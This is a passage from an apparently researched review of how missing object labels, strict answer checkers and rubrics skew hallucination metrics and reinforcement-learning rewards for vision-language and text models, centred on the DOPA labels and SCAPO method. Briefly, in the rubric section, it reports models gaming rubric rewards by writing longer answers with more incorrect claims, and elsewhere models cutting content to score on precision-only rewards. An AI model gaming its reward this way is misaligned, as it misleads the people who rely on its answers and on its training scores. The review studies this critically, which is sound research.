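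Even a low rate of missing labels can account for a large share of apparent hallucinations. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked this in *DASH*, their paper on a program that searches the web for images that lead models to report absent objects. They collected all 137 POPE questions to which PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, answered "yes" although COCO's labels implied "no". POPE would count each of these answers as a hallucination.

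When people looked at the images, about 35 (25.5%) contained the object PaliGemma had reported and about 31 (22.6%) were ambiguous. PaliGemma was clearly wrong in the other 71 or so.

This is consistent with the 1.7% error rate that Neuhaus and Hein found. PaliGemma answered yes to only about 3% of POPE's "no" questions, and a reasonably good model is much more likely to say yes when the object is there. Missing labels are therefore most concentrated among those yes answers, which a hallucination score counts as errors. The 25.5% comes from one model answering yes/no questions, so it may be different for captions, where the model chooses what to mention.

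As models improve, missing labels cause a larger share of their measured errors, because the models make fewer real errors while the labels remain missing. A model with perfect vision would answer yes to all of the roughly 77 questions that are labelled "no" even though the object is visible, and all of its apparent hallucinations would be labelling errors.

Augustin and colleagues' program did better than COCO's labels, although it relied on an object detector. They set the detector's threshold very low, so the program discarded any image with even weak evidence of the object. When people checked 3,800 of the remaining images, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. The low threshold also makes the program discard many usable images. A training score could similarly treat uncertain objects as neutral.

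### When people can't agree what is there

More careful annotators could mark the hidden chairs and the people behind glass, but they couldn't settle the ambiguous cases, which depend on what a category means. Neuhaus and Hein's examples include whether a teddy bear is a "bear" and whether an airport vehicle is a "car". COCO's annotators answered such questions inconsistently, so a model that always used the same definition would still be scored right on some images and wrong on others.

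Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, found similar cases when they revised POPE. In one, a table has a bag on it and no food, and people couldn't easily say whether it was a dining table. In another, a cat is lying on something that may or may not be a bed. They removed such questions and corrected others, including ones where annotators had marked a plate as a bowl or a computer monitor as a TV.

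On the random questions, Gemini-Pro-Vision's accuracy rose from 85.2% on the original test to 91.0% on the revised one, POPE-R, and GPT-4o's rose from 85.8% to 91.2%, though neither model had changed. The size of the increase is a little uncertain because the published share of "yes" answers is identical on both tests to two decimal places, which would be surprising if the team had removed questions and recalculated everything.

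Lin, Niu and colleagues also separated out objects that are not visible in an image but can be inferred from it. In one image, a girl is playing a Wii game, almost certainly in front of a TV that is outside the frame. The statement "There is a TV" is probably true of the room, but the photograph doesn't show one. They call such answers creative, though someone who wants to know only what the image shows would still count them as errors.

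Researchers still build on COCO's labels, with varying precautions. *CONCOR* draws its "hallucinated" options from categories that annotators left unmarked, and deliberately includes those that most often occur with the marked ones, as POPE's adversarial questions do. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) uses COCO-ReM, a systematic re-annotation, because the original labels miss objects. The DOPA labels that Long and colleagues made for training record absence as well as presence, so absence no longer has to be inferred from a blank.

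### Correct answers that a checker rejects

Text models can lose reward for correct answers too. In mathematics, developers often train a model using a program that compares its final answer with a stored one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the program can't recognise that two answers are equivalent, it gives a correct answer 0, much as CHAIR-i counts an object as an error when nobody labelled it.

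Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a checker rejects correct answers. A model wrote four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and a widely used checker, Prime Verifier, marked about 226,000 of the properly formatted answers wrong. Two language models then reviewed the rejected answers and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 of those found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of all responses. The most common causes of wrongful rejection were ordinary words in an answer, different formatting, and different notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

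The effect of wrongly rejecting an answer depends on the other answers in the group. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a model writes eight correct answers and the checker rejects one, the rejected answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others about +0.4, so training pushes the model away from a correct answer because of its form. If only one of the eight is correct and the checker rejects it, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer for about 50% of problems, while the language-model reviewers found none for 35%.

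Xu, Li and colleagues added a small language model that rechecks only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. With it, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7% on a test of answers that are hard to check. On three standard tests, accuracy changed by about a point in either direction, so the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of problem where Prime Verifier failed. Prime Verifier's errors penalize a correct result for being written in an unfamiliar way. Unlike errors from missing object labels, they don't grow with the number of true statements in an answer.

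### What a rubric leaves out

For longer answers, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Valid content that isn't on the list usually earns no credit. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs the judge to apply only the criteria it receives and not to add its own. *Autorubric* (2026) describes ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions with about 14 criteria each. Its coverage score is the weighted share of those criteria that an answer meets, so a correct and useful point outside them doesn't raise the score.

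Some of these omissions come from keeping the rubric short. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) reports that a rubric-writing program had many relevant requirements among its candidates, but its ranking step left them out of the final list. The result is based on only four held-out tasks, and a language model decided which criteria matched. *EvoRubric* (2026) tries to fill such gaps by asking a model to look for important strengths or flaws that the current criteria miss in the answers.

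In GRPO, good points outside the rubric earn no credit, so an answer that makes them may score below its group's average and be penalized with a negative advantage, even though no criterion counts against it. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a judge gives credit to an answer that omits a required action. That answer can then receive at least as much reinforcement as one that includes the action.

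However, rubrics don't generally push models to say less. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most of the reward in the rubrics it analyses comes from criteria for including something, because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of these criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of criteria about correctness and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The analysis is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the rubrics caused these changes, but a longer answer can earn more reward if it covers more of the points listed in the rubric and no criterion penalises the errors it adds.

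## Is it the labels or the training method that makes a model say less?

CHAIR-DPO reduced coverage, but it combined a short label list with a single verdict on each answer, so its results can't show which one caused the reduction. Long and colleagues suspected both, so they built a denser set of labels, DOPA, and a training method, SCAPO, that scores short parts of an answer separately. They changed the labels and the training method independently, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available vision-language model.

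### A label list made from the model's own answers

DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence) covers 5,000 images from COCO's training set. Long and colleagues chose its labels from the objects named in Qwen2.5-VL's descriptions of the images. They kept objects that were named often, that a viewer could confirm by looking, and that overlapped little with one another. They used GPT-5.5 to group these candidates into a draft list, which they then edited by hand. The final list has 160 labels and 894 aliases, which are the words that count as naming a label. The labeling instructions cover sky, grass and street, which COCO's designers had left out.

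Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, judged separately whether each label was present in each image, for a total of 800,000 judgments. It marked an average of 10.75 labels per image as present.

The judge could only answer "supported" or "unsupported", and was told to choose "unsupported" when unsure. If a backpack is too small or too well hidden for the judge to be certain, DOPA records it as absent, and a model that correctly mentions it loses reward. DOPA has nothing like the "ambiguous" category that Neuhaus and Hein used when they rechecked POPE.

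The team wrote longer definitions for labels that the judge applied inconsistently. For example, a menu counts as a "book" only if it is clearly a booklet. The judge considers "chair" and "bench" together, and a sofa counts as neither. These definitions make the labels more consistent, but they also mean a model can lose reward for using a word in a slightly different sense.

### What thirty error-free checks can show

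People then checked the verdicts on 30 randomly chosen images for each label. If they found an error, the team revised the instructions, had the judge annotate the images again and drew another 30. They stopped when a round contained no errors.

Thirty checks without an error are weaker evidence than they sound. Statistically, they rule out error rates above about 10% with 95% confidence, but not rates below that. Repeating the check until it succeeds weakens it further, since a bad set of labels gets several chances to pass. The last column below assumes that the revisions between rounds made no difference:

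| True error rate of a label | Chance of passing one round | Chance of passing at least one of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 98% |
| 5% | 21% | 52% |
| 10% | 4% | 12% |

Rare objects are a bigger problem. Of the 160 labels, 76 are marked present in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images, or under 2%. A random sample of 30 images contains no positive case 55% of the time for an object in 2% of images, and 74% of the time for an object in 1%. If the judge misses half the images that contain an object in the 1% group, it is wrong on only 0.5% of all images, and its labels pass a round 86% of the time. But a model that correctly names the object would lose reward half the time.

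The checks look better when pooled, since 160 labels with 30 clean checks each make 4,800 verdicts without an error. But most of those verdicts are probably easy because the object is obviously absent, and Long and colleagues don't say how many rounds each label needed. Checking 30 images marked present and 30 marked absent for each label would have tested rare labels much better. The team partly made up for this by comparing the model's claims with the first version of the labels, which focuses on the cases that matter in training.

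They labeled the test images with the same list and procedure. If the judge tends to miss a certain kind of object, it will miss it in both training and testing, so the scores on DOPA's labels won't reveal the mistake.

### Scoring one clause at a time

SCAPO (subsentence-level credit assignment for on-policy optimisation) splits each answer into subsentences, which are roughly clauses, and looks up the objects named in each one. With the coefficients that Long and colleagues used, the reward for a subsentence is the first of these that applies:

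$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it names a listed object that is labelled absent} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it names no listed object} \\ +1 & \text{if it names a present object for the first time} \\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats objects already named} \end{cases}$$

Every word in the subsentence receives that reward, regardless of the rest of the answer. Training makes words with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely.

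In the park photograph from earlier, suppose the list again includes person, bench, dog, bicycle, backpack and frisbee, but this time someone has labelled the backpack. The rule would score a description as follows:

| Subsentence | Listed objects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A woman sits on a bench, | person and bench, both new | +1 |
| a dog lies at her feet, | dog, new | +1 |
| a backpack is under the bench, | backpack, new; bench, repeated | +1 |
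| a frisbee lies nearby, | frisbee, absent | −1 |
| the dog looks sleepy, | dog, repeated | 0 |
| and a lamp post stands behind them. | none | −0.1 |

Long and colleagues capped the reward, so the first subsentence earns only 1 point even though it names two new objects. Adding a second object to a subsentence can't raise its reward, but if that object is false, the reward drops from +1 to −1. This favours spreading objects over several subsentences.

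The rule is fairly tolerant of doubt. If a new object has a probability $q$ of being labelled absent, a subsentence that names only that object earns on average

$$(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q$$

which is positive whenever the object is more likely than not to be labelled present. Under a reward based on the hallucination rate, by contrast, naming an object helps only if its risk is below the answer's current rate, often 10% or 15%. Even with 10% of labels missing, naming an object that is certainly there would still earn 0.8 on average.

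The lamp post gets a 0.1 penalty even though it is real and worth mentioning. An empty remark about the peaceful atmosphere would get the same penalty, as would an invented fountain if fountains weren't on the list. Long and colleagues included the penalty to discourage generic filler. They acknowledge that unlisted concepts receive "limited training signal", but under their formula that signal is a small penalty. Removing the penalty slightly worsened the model's results on MMHal-Bench, a separate hallucination test, so it seems to help somewhat overall.

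### Same method, different labels

To isolate the effect of the labels, Long and colleagues trained one model with SCAPO on COCO's labels and another with SCAPO on DOPA's. They scored both models against both lists:

| Training | Hallucination rate, COCO list | Coverage, COCO list | Hallucination rate, DOPA list | Coverage, DOPA list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 64.3% | 11.8% | 50.5% |
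| SCAPO with COCO labels | 13.9% | 78.8% | 11.6% | 52.0% |
| SCAPO with DOPA labels | 13.4% | 73.7% | 9.4% | 69.6% |

Training on COCO's sparse labels didn't make the model say less. Coverage rose and the hallucination rate fell slightly on both lists, but coverage improved mostly for objects the model could be rewarded for mentioning. It rose by 14.5 percentage points on COCO's list and by only 1.5 on the 160-label list. With DOPA's labels, it rose by 9.4 points on COCO's list and 19.1 on the 160-label list. COCO's labels gave better coverage than DOPA's on COCO's list, so someone who tested only on that list would conclude that the sparse labels were better.

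The model trained on COCO's labels may also have stopped naming some objects that weren't on COCO's list. Before training, its answers correctly named about 2.3 COCO objects per image. That was 64.3% coverage, so each image had about 3.6 COCO objects on average. Raising coverage to 78.8% adds about half an object per image. On the DOPA list, which has 10.75 objects per image, the gain of 1.5 points is about a sixth of an object. If the DOPA list includes most of COCO's categories, the model must have named about a third of an object fewer per image from the rest of the list. The estimate is rough because the averages come from different images and the two lists may define some objects differently.

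Long and colleagues explain DOPA's advantage by how much of an answer it can judge. They sampled eight answers for each training example and counted what each set of labels could assess:

| Average per answer | COCO labels | DOPA labels |
|---|---|---|
| Objects judged | 2.73 | 5.13 |
| – correct | 2.32 | 4.37 |
| – hallucinated | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Subsentences | 6.33 | 6.37 |
| – supported by the labels | 2.62 | 3.46 |
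| – hallucinated | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| – no judged object | 3.26 | 2.10 |

The last row is the share left after subtracting the two kinds of judged subsentence. About 52% of subsentences name no object covered by COCO's labels, compared with 33% for DOPA's. Each of these subsentences carries a penalty of 0.1, however accurate it is. Doubling the length of the label list therefore removed only about a third of the unjudged text. The rest probably includes rare objects and general remarks.

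DOPA's labels also identify more hallucinated objects, 0.76 per answer against 0.41 with COCO's labels, although about 15% of the judged objects are hallucinated in both cases. So a model trained on COCO's labels isn't penalized for many of its hallucinations or rewarded for many of its true statements.

### Same labels, different methods

Long and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, which change how the length of an answer affects its weight in training. All three used DOPA's labels. To compare methods, the researchers combined accuracy and coverage into a caption score:

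$$\text{Caption score} = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

where $P$ is one minus the hallucination rate and $C$ is coverage. This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low, so a model can't get a good score by naming almost nothing.

| Method | Caption score, COCO list | Caption score, DOPA list |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| GRPO, DOPA labels | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| Dr. GRPO, DOPA labels | 65.1 | 47.4 |
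| DAPO, DOPA labels | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO, COCO labels | 82.3 | 65.5 |
| SCAPO, DOPA labels | 79.6 | 78.7 |

The scores for SCAPO with COCO labels follow from the hallucination rates and coverage given earlier.

All three GRPO-type methods left the model worse than it was before training, despite DOPA's denser labels. If these models hallucinated no more than the untrained one, their scores on the DOPA list imply that coverage fell from 50.5% to about 35% for GRPO, 31% for Dr. GRPO and 20% for DAPO. SCAPO did better with COCO's sparse labels than GRPO did with DOPA's, even when scored on the DOPA list.

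Coverage counts only listed objects, so a model could lose coverage while saying more about other things. Long and colleagues checked this with FaithScore, which uses a language model to split each answer into individual statements and judge whether they are true. When asked for detailed descriptions, the untrained model averaged 41.63 statements, the GRPO model 31.65 (24% fewer) and the DAPO model 24.31 (42% fewer). A larger share of the two trained models' statements was true.

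These counts include false statements, so part of the drop is welcome. But if GRPO had removed only false statements, at least 24% of the untrained model's statements would have been false, and for DAPO at least 42%. The untrained model's hallucination rate for objects was only 12% to 15%. Unless it was far less accurate about everything else, both methods must also have removed many true statements.

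SCAPO made the model's statements more accurate while keeping their number close to the untrained model's. Coverage also rose by 19 points, or about two more listed objects per image, so those objects may have replaced other content. The reward would encourage this, because it increases with listed objects and decreases slightly with everything else.

SCAPO also improved a newer model, Qwen3-VL, but by less. Its caption score on the DOPA list rose from 67.1 to 73.1, while Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 64.2 to 78.7.

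### How one score affects a whole answer

GRPO gives every word in an answer the same credit. *BALTO* (2026), a paper on hallucination in text models, points out that if a few hallucinated words give an answer a below-average reward, training makes its accurate words less likely too.

Suppose a model writes eight descriptions of the park. Six read "A woman sits on a bench with a dog". The other two also mention the backpack and the invented frisbee. The labels are complete, so five listed objects are present: the person, bench, dog, bicycle and backpack.

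If the reward depends only on the hallucination rate, the short descriptions have a perfect 0% and the long ones have 20%, because one of their five objects is false. If the reward is the caption score, the short descriptions get 0.75, since they are entirely accurate but cover three of the five objects. The long ones get 0.80, with 80% accuracy and 80% coverage. After GRPO compares the eight rewards, the words receive this credit:

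| Words | GRPO, hallucination rate | GRPO, caption score | SCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | +0.58 | −0.58 | +1 |
| Backpack in a long description | −1.73 | +1.73 | +1 |
| Frisbee in a long description | −1.73 | +1.73 | −1 |

The SCAPO column applies when the backpack and the frisbee are in separate subsentences. Either whole-answer reward gives the backpack and the frisbee the same credit, so one comparison can't teach the model to mention the backpack and leave out the frisbee. Scoring the hallucination rate discourages both, and scoring accuracy and coverage together encourages both.

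The training curves in Long and colleagues' paper follow this pattern:

| What the model is rewarded for | Unit that receives credit | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low hallucination rate | whole answer | falls to 4% | falls sharply |
| Caption score | whole answer | rises to 17% | rises |
| Individual objects | object | rises, unstable | rises, unstable |
| SCAPO reward | subsentence | stays under control | rises steadily |

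Giving credit to individual objects was the finest-grained option, but it didn't work well. The paper suggests this is because it breaks up the meaning of the text. A subsentence makes sense by itself and is still small enough to separate most errors from most true statements.

The undeserved credit in the park example would partly average out over many groups, because the backpack would also appear in some answers without the frisbee, and those would do better than average. But longer answers contain more errors, and that effect doesn't average out. If a sentence about the backpack usually leads the model to keep going, and it often invents something later, training on the hallucination rate will discourage that sentence even though it's true. SCAPO avoids this by ignoring what comes later, but that also means it can't discourage a true sentence that reliably leads the model into an invention.

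*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) localises the penalty in another way. A checking model finds the wrong words in an answer, and training penalises those words more heavily than the rest. But the correct words still receive the credit given to the whole answer. If that credit is −1 and the extra penalty is 50%, the wrong word "frisbee" gets −1.5 and the correct word "backpack" gets −1. Training still discourages the model from mentioning the backpack, though less strongly than the frisbee.

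### What the score counts

Long and colleagues blame the GRPO models' loss of coverage on giving every word in an answer the same credit. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because SCAPO not only assigns credit differently but also rewards each newly mentioned object and doesn't compare answers within a group. They also don't state which whole-answer reward the three GRPO-type models received. The training curves suggest a narrower explanation, that the loss came from using the hallucination rate as the reward. Switching to the caption score turned the loss of coverage into a gain, although both rewards gave one score to the whole answer.

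A separate experiment supports this, with sparse labels as well as a single score. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, trained InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, with COCO's labels for the 80 categories. They compared a reward based only on the hallucination rate with one that used the same formula as the caption score:

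| Reward | Hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.1% | 71.3% |
| Hallucination rate only | 6.3% | 20.6% |
| Accuracy and coverage | 6.8% | 70.2% |

When coverage was added to the reward, the model named almost as many of the listed objects as before, even though the labels were sparse and each caption received a single score. Its hallucination rate was only half a point higher. Each model was trained only once, but a difference of 50 points is unlikely to be chance.

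Coverage measures only the 80 COCO categories, so it can't show whether the captions lost other accurate details. Their average length fell from 110 to 81 tokens (words or pieces of words), which Nguyen and colleagues attribute mainly to the removal of redundant and invented details. In one of their examples, the original caption describes a skier passing a series of orange flags. The researchers don't mark the flags as a hallucination, but the trained model's caption omits them. COCO has no category for flags, so neither the reward nor the coverage figure could reflect the loss.

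There is also an apparent conflict between the two studies. Rewarding the caption score raised the hallucination rate to 17% for Long and colleagues, while the same formula lowered it from 27.1% to 6.8% for Nguyen and colleagues. The models' starting points may explain much of the difference. The formula puts more weight on whichever of the two numbers is lower. For a small change, the value of an extra point of coverage relative to an extra point of accuracy is

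$$\frac{\partial F/\partial C}{\partial F/\partial P} = \left(\frac{P}{C}\right)^2$$

where $F$ is the caption score. InstructBLIP started with 72.9% accuracy and 71.3% coverage, so a point of either was worth about the same. On DOPA's labels, Qwen2.5-VL started with 88.2% accuracy and 50.5% coverage, which made a point of coverage worth about three points of accuracy. Mentioning more objects and accepting more errors was therefore a good way for Qwen2.5-VL to raise its score. A longer label list makes this more likely, because no ordinary description covers most of a long list. The training setups also differed. Nguyen and colleagues left the language model itself unchanged and trained only a short learned prompt, which limits how far its behaviour can move.

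Removing the label list doesn't solve the problem either. In the baseline experiments of *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro-Preview looked at an image and gave each caption an overall score from 0 to 10, so it could give credit for anything it recognised. Training Qwen3-VL-32B on these scores with GRPO quickly reduced hallucinations, but the captions became much shorter and left out more facts. On a separate captioning benchmark, the model's average score fell from 69.5 to 65.8. When the judge also saw a reference caption, the average fell to 67.9 instead.

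The judge may have detected errors more easily than omissions. In one model's captions, it found an average of 0.80 missing facts per caption when it also had human-written descriptions, but only 0.44 without them. If a judge misses omissions, its scores will reward short, safe captions even if it is instructed to reward completeness.

*ClaimDiff-RL* instead asks the judge to list the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, check each one against the image and record the errors in both captions, including omissions. A formula then turns the errors into a reward. The version that compares the two captions' errors raised the benchmark score to 71.5. Changing the formula's weights to penalise severe errors more heavily reduced hallucinations from 2.18 to 1.32 per caption but raised missing facts from 0.49 to 0.92.

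The model still received a single number for each caption, so this improvement didn't depend on assigning credit to parts of a caption. The same Gemini model wrote the reference captions, supplied the rewards and counted the hallucinations and missing facts, which could make the method look better than it is. Three human experts agreed with 87% of about 300 of its judgements, and the benchmark score is separate evidence that the captions improved.

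Text models can also learn to say less without any list of objects. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that rewarding only the share of true claims produced much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with one correct fact gets the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty, and it's far easier to produce. When they added a reward that grows with the number of supported claims, the model answered one question about an immigration lawyer with a long list of facts about immigration law, so they added a third term for whether the answer was better than the original model's. With all three, answers contained 23% more factual statements on average and the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points. This method, too, used GRPO with one score per answer.

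The results can be arranged by what the labels covered, what the score counted and where the credit went:

| Experiment | Labels | Score counts omissions? | Credit goes to | Effect on content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues, hallucination rate | 160 categories | no | whole answer | much less coverage |
| Long and colleagues, caption score | 160 categories | yes | whole answer | more coverage, more errors |
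| Long and colleagues, SCAPO with COCO labels | COCO | indirectly, by rewarding new objects | subsentence | more coverage, mainly on COCO's list |
| Nguyen and colleagues, hallucination rate | COCO, 80 categories | no | whole answer | much less coverage |
| Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy and coverage | COCO, 80 categories | yes | whole answer | about the same coverage |
| *ClaimDiff-RL*, overall score | no list | unreliably | whole answer | more missing facts |

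In these experiments, models said less when the score penalised errors and gave little or no credit for completeness. Label density alone doesn't determine whether a model says less. The label list still matters because it determines which true statements can earn credit, and a model trained on a short list may become more complete only about the things on that list. Finer credit assignment helps separate a true statement from the error next to it, which is a different problem.

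## Do the gains carry over to other hallucination tests?

SCAPO's largest gain in coverage came when Long and colleagues tested the model on the same 160 labels they had used to train it. People who use the model will show it things outside those 160 categories, and they will ask questions as well as request descriptions. Transfer is the extent to which behaviour trained with one set of labels also improves results on tests with other labels or another format. A gain may have to survive a change in:

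- the labels, when the test covers different objects from the training data;
- the format, when the test asks yes/no questions instead of requesting a description;
- the judge, when a language model reads the answer instead of a program looking up words in a list.

Long and colleagues used three outside tests. One of them, AMBER, has its own object labels and two parts. The caption part measures hallucination and coverage, and the yes/no part has questions about whether objects exist, what attributes they have and how they relate to one another.

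MMHal-Bench consists of 96 questions about images that require written answers (*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, 2026). A language model compares each answer with a human-written one and rates it from 0 to 6. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that contain hallucinations, so it isn't comparable with CHAIR-i.

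The PhD benchmark consists of yes/no questions in four versions. One is plain, two add misleading text to the question, and the last uses generated images that contradict common sense.

### The same method on other labels

Long and colleagues also ran AMBER on the SCAPO models trained with COCO's and DOPA's labels:

| Training | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Invented objects per 100 labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
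| None | 4.9% | 64.0% | 3.3 |
| SCAPO with COCO labels | 4.6% | 66.1% | 3.2 |
| SCAPO with DOPA labels | 4.8% | 73.2% | 3.7 |

COCO's labels raised coverage by 14.5 points on COCO's own list but by only 2.1 on AMBER, about a seventh as much. DOPA's labels raised it by 19.1 points on DOPA's list and by 9.2 on AMBER, about half as much. These fractions are rough, because a point of coverage may be harder to gain on one list than on another, but the gains from DOPA's longer list clearly transferred better.

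The hallucination rate hardly changed on AMBER, and it was slightly better with COCO's labels. The last column shows what the rates mean in objects. If a model correctly names $C$ of every 100 labelled objects, and a share $h$ of everything it names is false, then the number of false objects is

$$\frac{C\,h}{1-h}$$

With DOPA's labels, the model named about nine more real objects per 100 and also invented slightly more. The same thing happened on DOPA's own list. The hallucination rate there fell from 11.8% to 9.4% because the model named so many more real objects, even though the number of invented objects rose from 6.8 to 7.2 per 100 labelled.

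That is still a very good trade for most users, and each object the model names is now more likely to be real. But Long and colleagues attribute SCAPO's improvements to "precise hallucination suppression", and the object counts don't support that, since almost all of the improvement that carried over to AMBER was in coverage.

### One question out of 96

On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 39.6% to 34.4% with COCO's sparse labels and to 33.3% with DOPA's labels. The benchmark has 96 questions, so these rates correspond to 38, 33 and 32 hallucinated answers. Most of the improvement therefore came with COCO's labels, and DOPA's labels resulted in only one fewer hallucinated answer than COCO's.

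The average rating was also higher for DOPA's labels, at 3.52 against 3.45, but a language-model judge's ratings vary slightly from run to run, and that alone could explain the 0.07 gap. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, ran the test three times for each of their models, and the average ratings had standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.09.

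Even the six-answer improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance. Long and colleagues give only the totals, not how many answers training corrected and how many it spoiled. If it corrected six and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about 3% of the time. If it corrected nine and spoiled three, the figure would be about 15%.

The same caution applies to the tests of SCAPO's parts, which also used MMHal-Bench. The evidence for penalising subsentences that name no listed object is a difference of one answer in the hallucination rate and 0.06 in the average rating.

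### From describing to answering yes or no

A model that describes images better won't necessarily answer yes/no questions better. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) used openly available language models to find false objects in free descriptions from a large selection of models, and compared the results with those from tests with fixed question formats. Models that hallucinated less on fixed questions didn't hallucinate less in descriptions, and the two were often anti-correlated. The models differed in many ways, so this doesn't show that improving one ability damages the other. Kaul and colleagues also reduced both kinds of hallucination with a simple change to the training data.

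Long and colleagues' results are closer to a controlled test, because every method started from the same Qwen2.5-VL model. The caption scores here combine accuracy and coverage, as before:

| Method | AMBER captions | AMBER yes/no accuracy | PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.5 | 83.9 | 66.6 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 71.8 | 61.0 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| SymMPO | 75.5 | 85.4 | 68.0 |
| VTI | 47.7 | 85.9 | 65.4 |
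| GRPO | 69.9 | 83.8 | 66.6 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 83.1 | 64.5 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 87.4 | 72.6 |

Plain DPO was the only method besides SCAPO to improve captions on AMBER, on COCO's list and on DOPA's list. But it also lowered accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions by 12 points, leaving the model less than 6 points above what it would score by always giving the more common answer. That score would be about 66%, because the untrained model's accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about two-thirds of the questions have the same correct answer.

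On PhD, DPO's losses were largest on the two versions that include misleading text with the question, where its scores fell from 68.2 to 52.9 and from 62.1 to 52.4. Its score on images that contradict common sense rose from 59.5 to 67.9, so worse vision alone doesn't explain the losses. The model may have become easier to mislead with text, but Long and colleagues don't investigate the cause. The way they built the training data isn't enough to explain the losses, because mDPO, a version of DPO adapted to images, used preference data from the same source and lost only one point on AMBER's questions.

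By contrast, VTI, which adjusts the model's internal activations while the model is writing, had the second-highest yes/no accuracy but the lowest caption score. Of the 11 methods compared, six raised yes/no accuracy on AMBER, and all of those except SCAPO lowered the caption score.

After GRPO training, the model's captions lost much of their coverage, but on yes/no tests it answered AMBER's questions almost exactly as well as before and had the same PhD score. The model could apparently still recognise many of the objects it had stopped mentioning. Anyone who tested it only with yes/no questions would have missed the drop in coverage, which was the training's main effect, and concluded that the training did nothing.

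### Letting the model read its own description

The SCAPO model scored 87.4% on AMBER's questions after first describing each image without seeing the question. It then received the image, its own description and the question together. Because of this extra step, the score is not clear evidence that better descriptions lead to better answers.

Long and colleagues also gave the untrained model this help:

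| Model | How it answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | directly | 83.9% |
| Untrained | after reading its own description | 86.9% |
| SCAPO-trained | after reading its own description | 87.4% |

Writing a description first, which requires no training, accounted for 3.0 points of the 3.5-point gain. SCAPO training added the other 0.5 points. The description removed about a fifth of the untrained model's mistakes, and training removed about 4% of those that remained.

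The main comparison therefore doesn't test the models under the same conditions. The untrained model scored 83.9% without a description, and Long and colleagues never say that the other methods had one. SymMPO, another variant of DPO, scored 85.4% and described images about as well as the untrained model. If a description raised its score by the same 3 points, it would reach 88.4% and beat SCAPO. This is only a guess, but it would have been easy to check.

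There is also no result for the SCAPO model answering directly, which would show whether training on descriptions changed its ability to answer questions. The half-point gain could come entirely from having a better description to read. On PhD, SCAPO gained 6 points over the untrained model, but there is no separate figure for the untrained model with a description, so we can't tell how much of that gain came from training.

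A description may help, even though the model already has the image, because it fixes the model's interpretation before a question suggests a different one. If so, the benefit should depend on the description's accuracy, and errors in it could carry over into the answers. The small additional gain from SCAPO is consistent with this explanation, but it also suggests that much fuller descriptions help only a little, at least on these questions.

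### Replacing the list with a language model

Researchers had been trying to move beyond COCO's 80 categories for some time before DOPA. In *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023) introduced a test called OpenCHAIR. A language model wrote captions in the style of COCO's but with more varied objects, and an image generator produced a picture for each. After the team removed about 3% of the pairs by hand, roughly 5,000 images remained, with 2,400 types of object, more than half of which appear three times or fewer.

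OpenCHAIR scores a model by extracting the objects from the model's description of each image. A language model then uses the original caption to decide whether an image with that caption contains each object. In one example, the original caption is about a child playing the drums, but the model being tested describes a man playing the guitar. CHAIR finds no error because its synonym table puts "man" and "child" in the same category and its object list doesn't include guitars. OpenCHAIR counts both the man and the guitar as hallucinations.

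Ben-Kish and colleagues checked over 400 of each measure's decisions by hand. They used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to real and hallucinated objects so that the real ones, which are much more common, don't dominate the score. OpenCHAIR scored between 93.0% and 94.5%, depending on the captioning model, and CHAIR between 77.4% and 89.9%. They checked each measure on its own images, so this isn't a direct comparison on the same captions.

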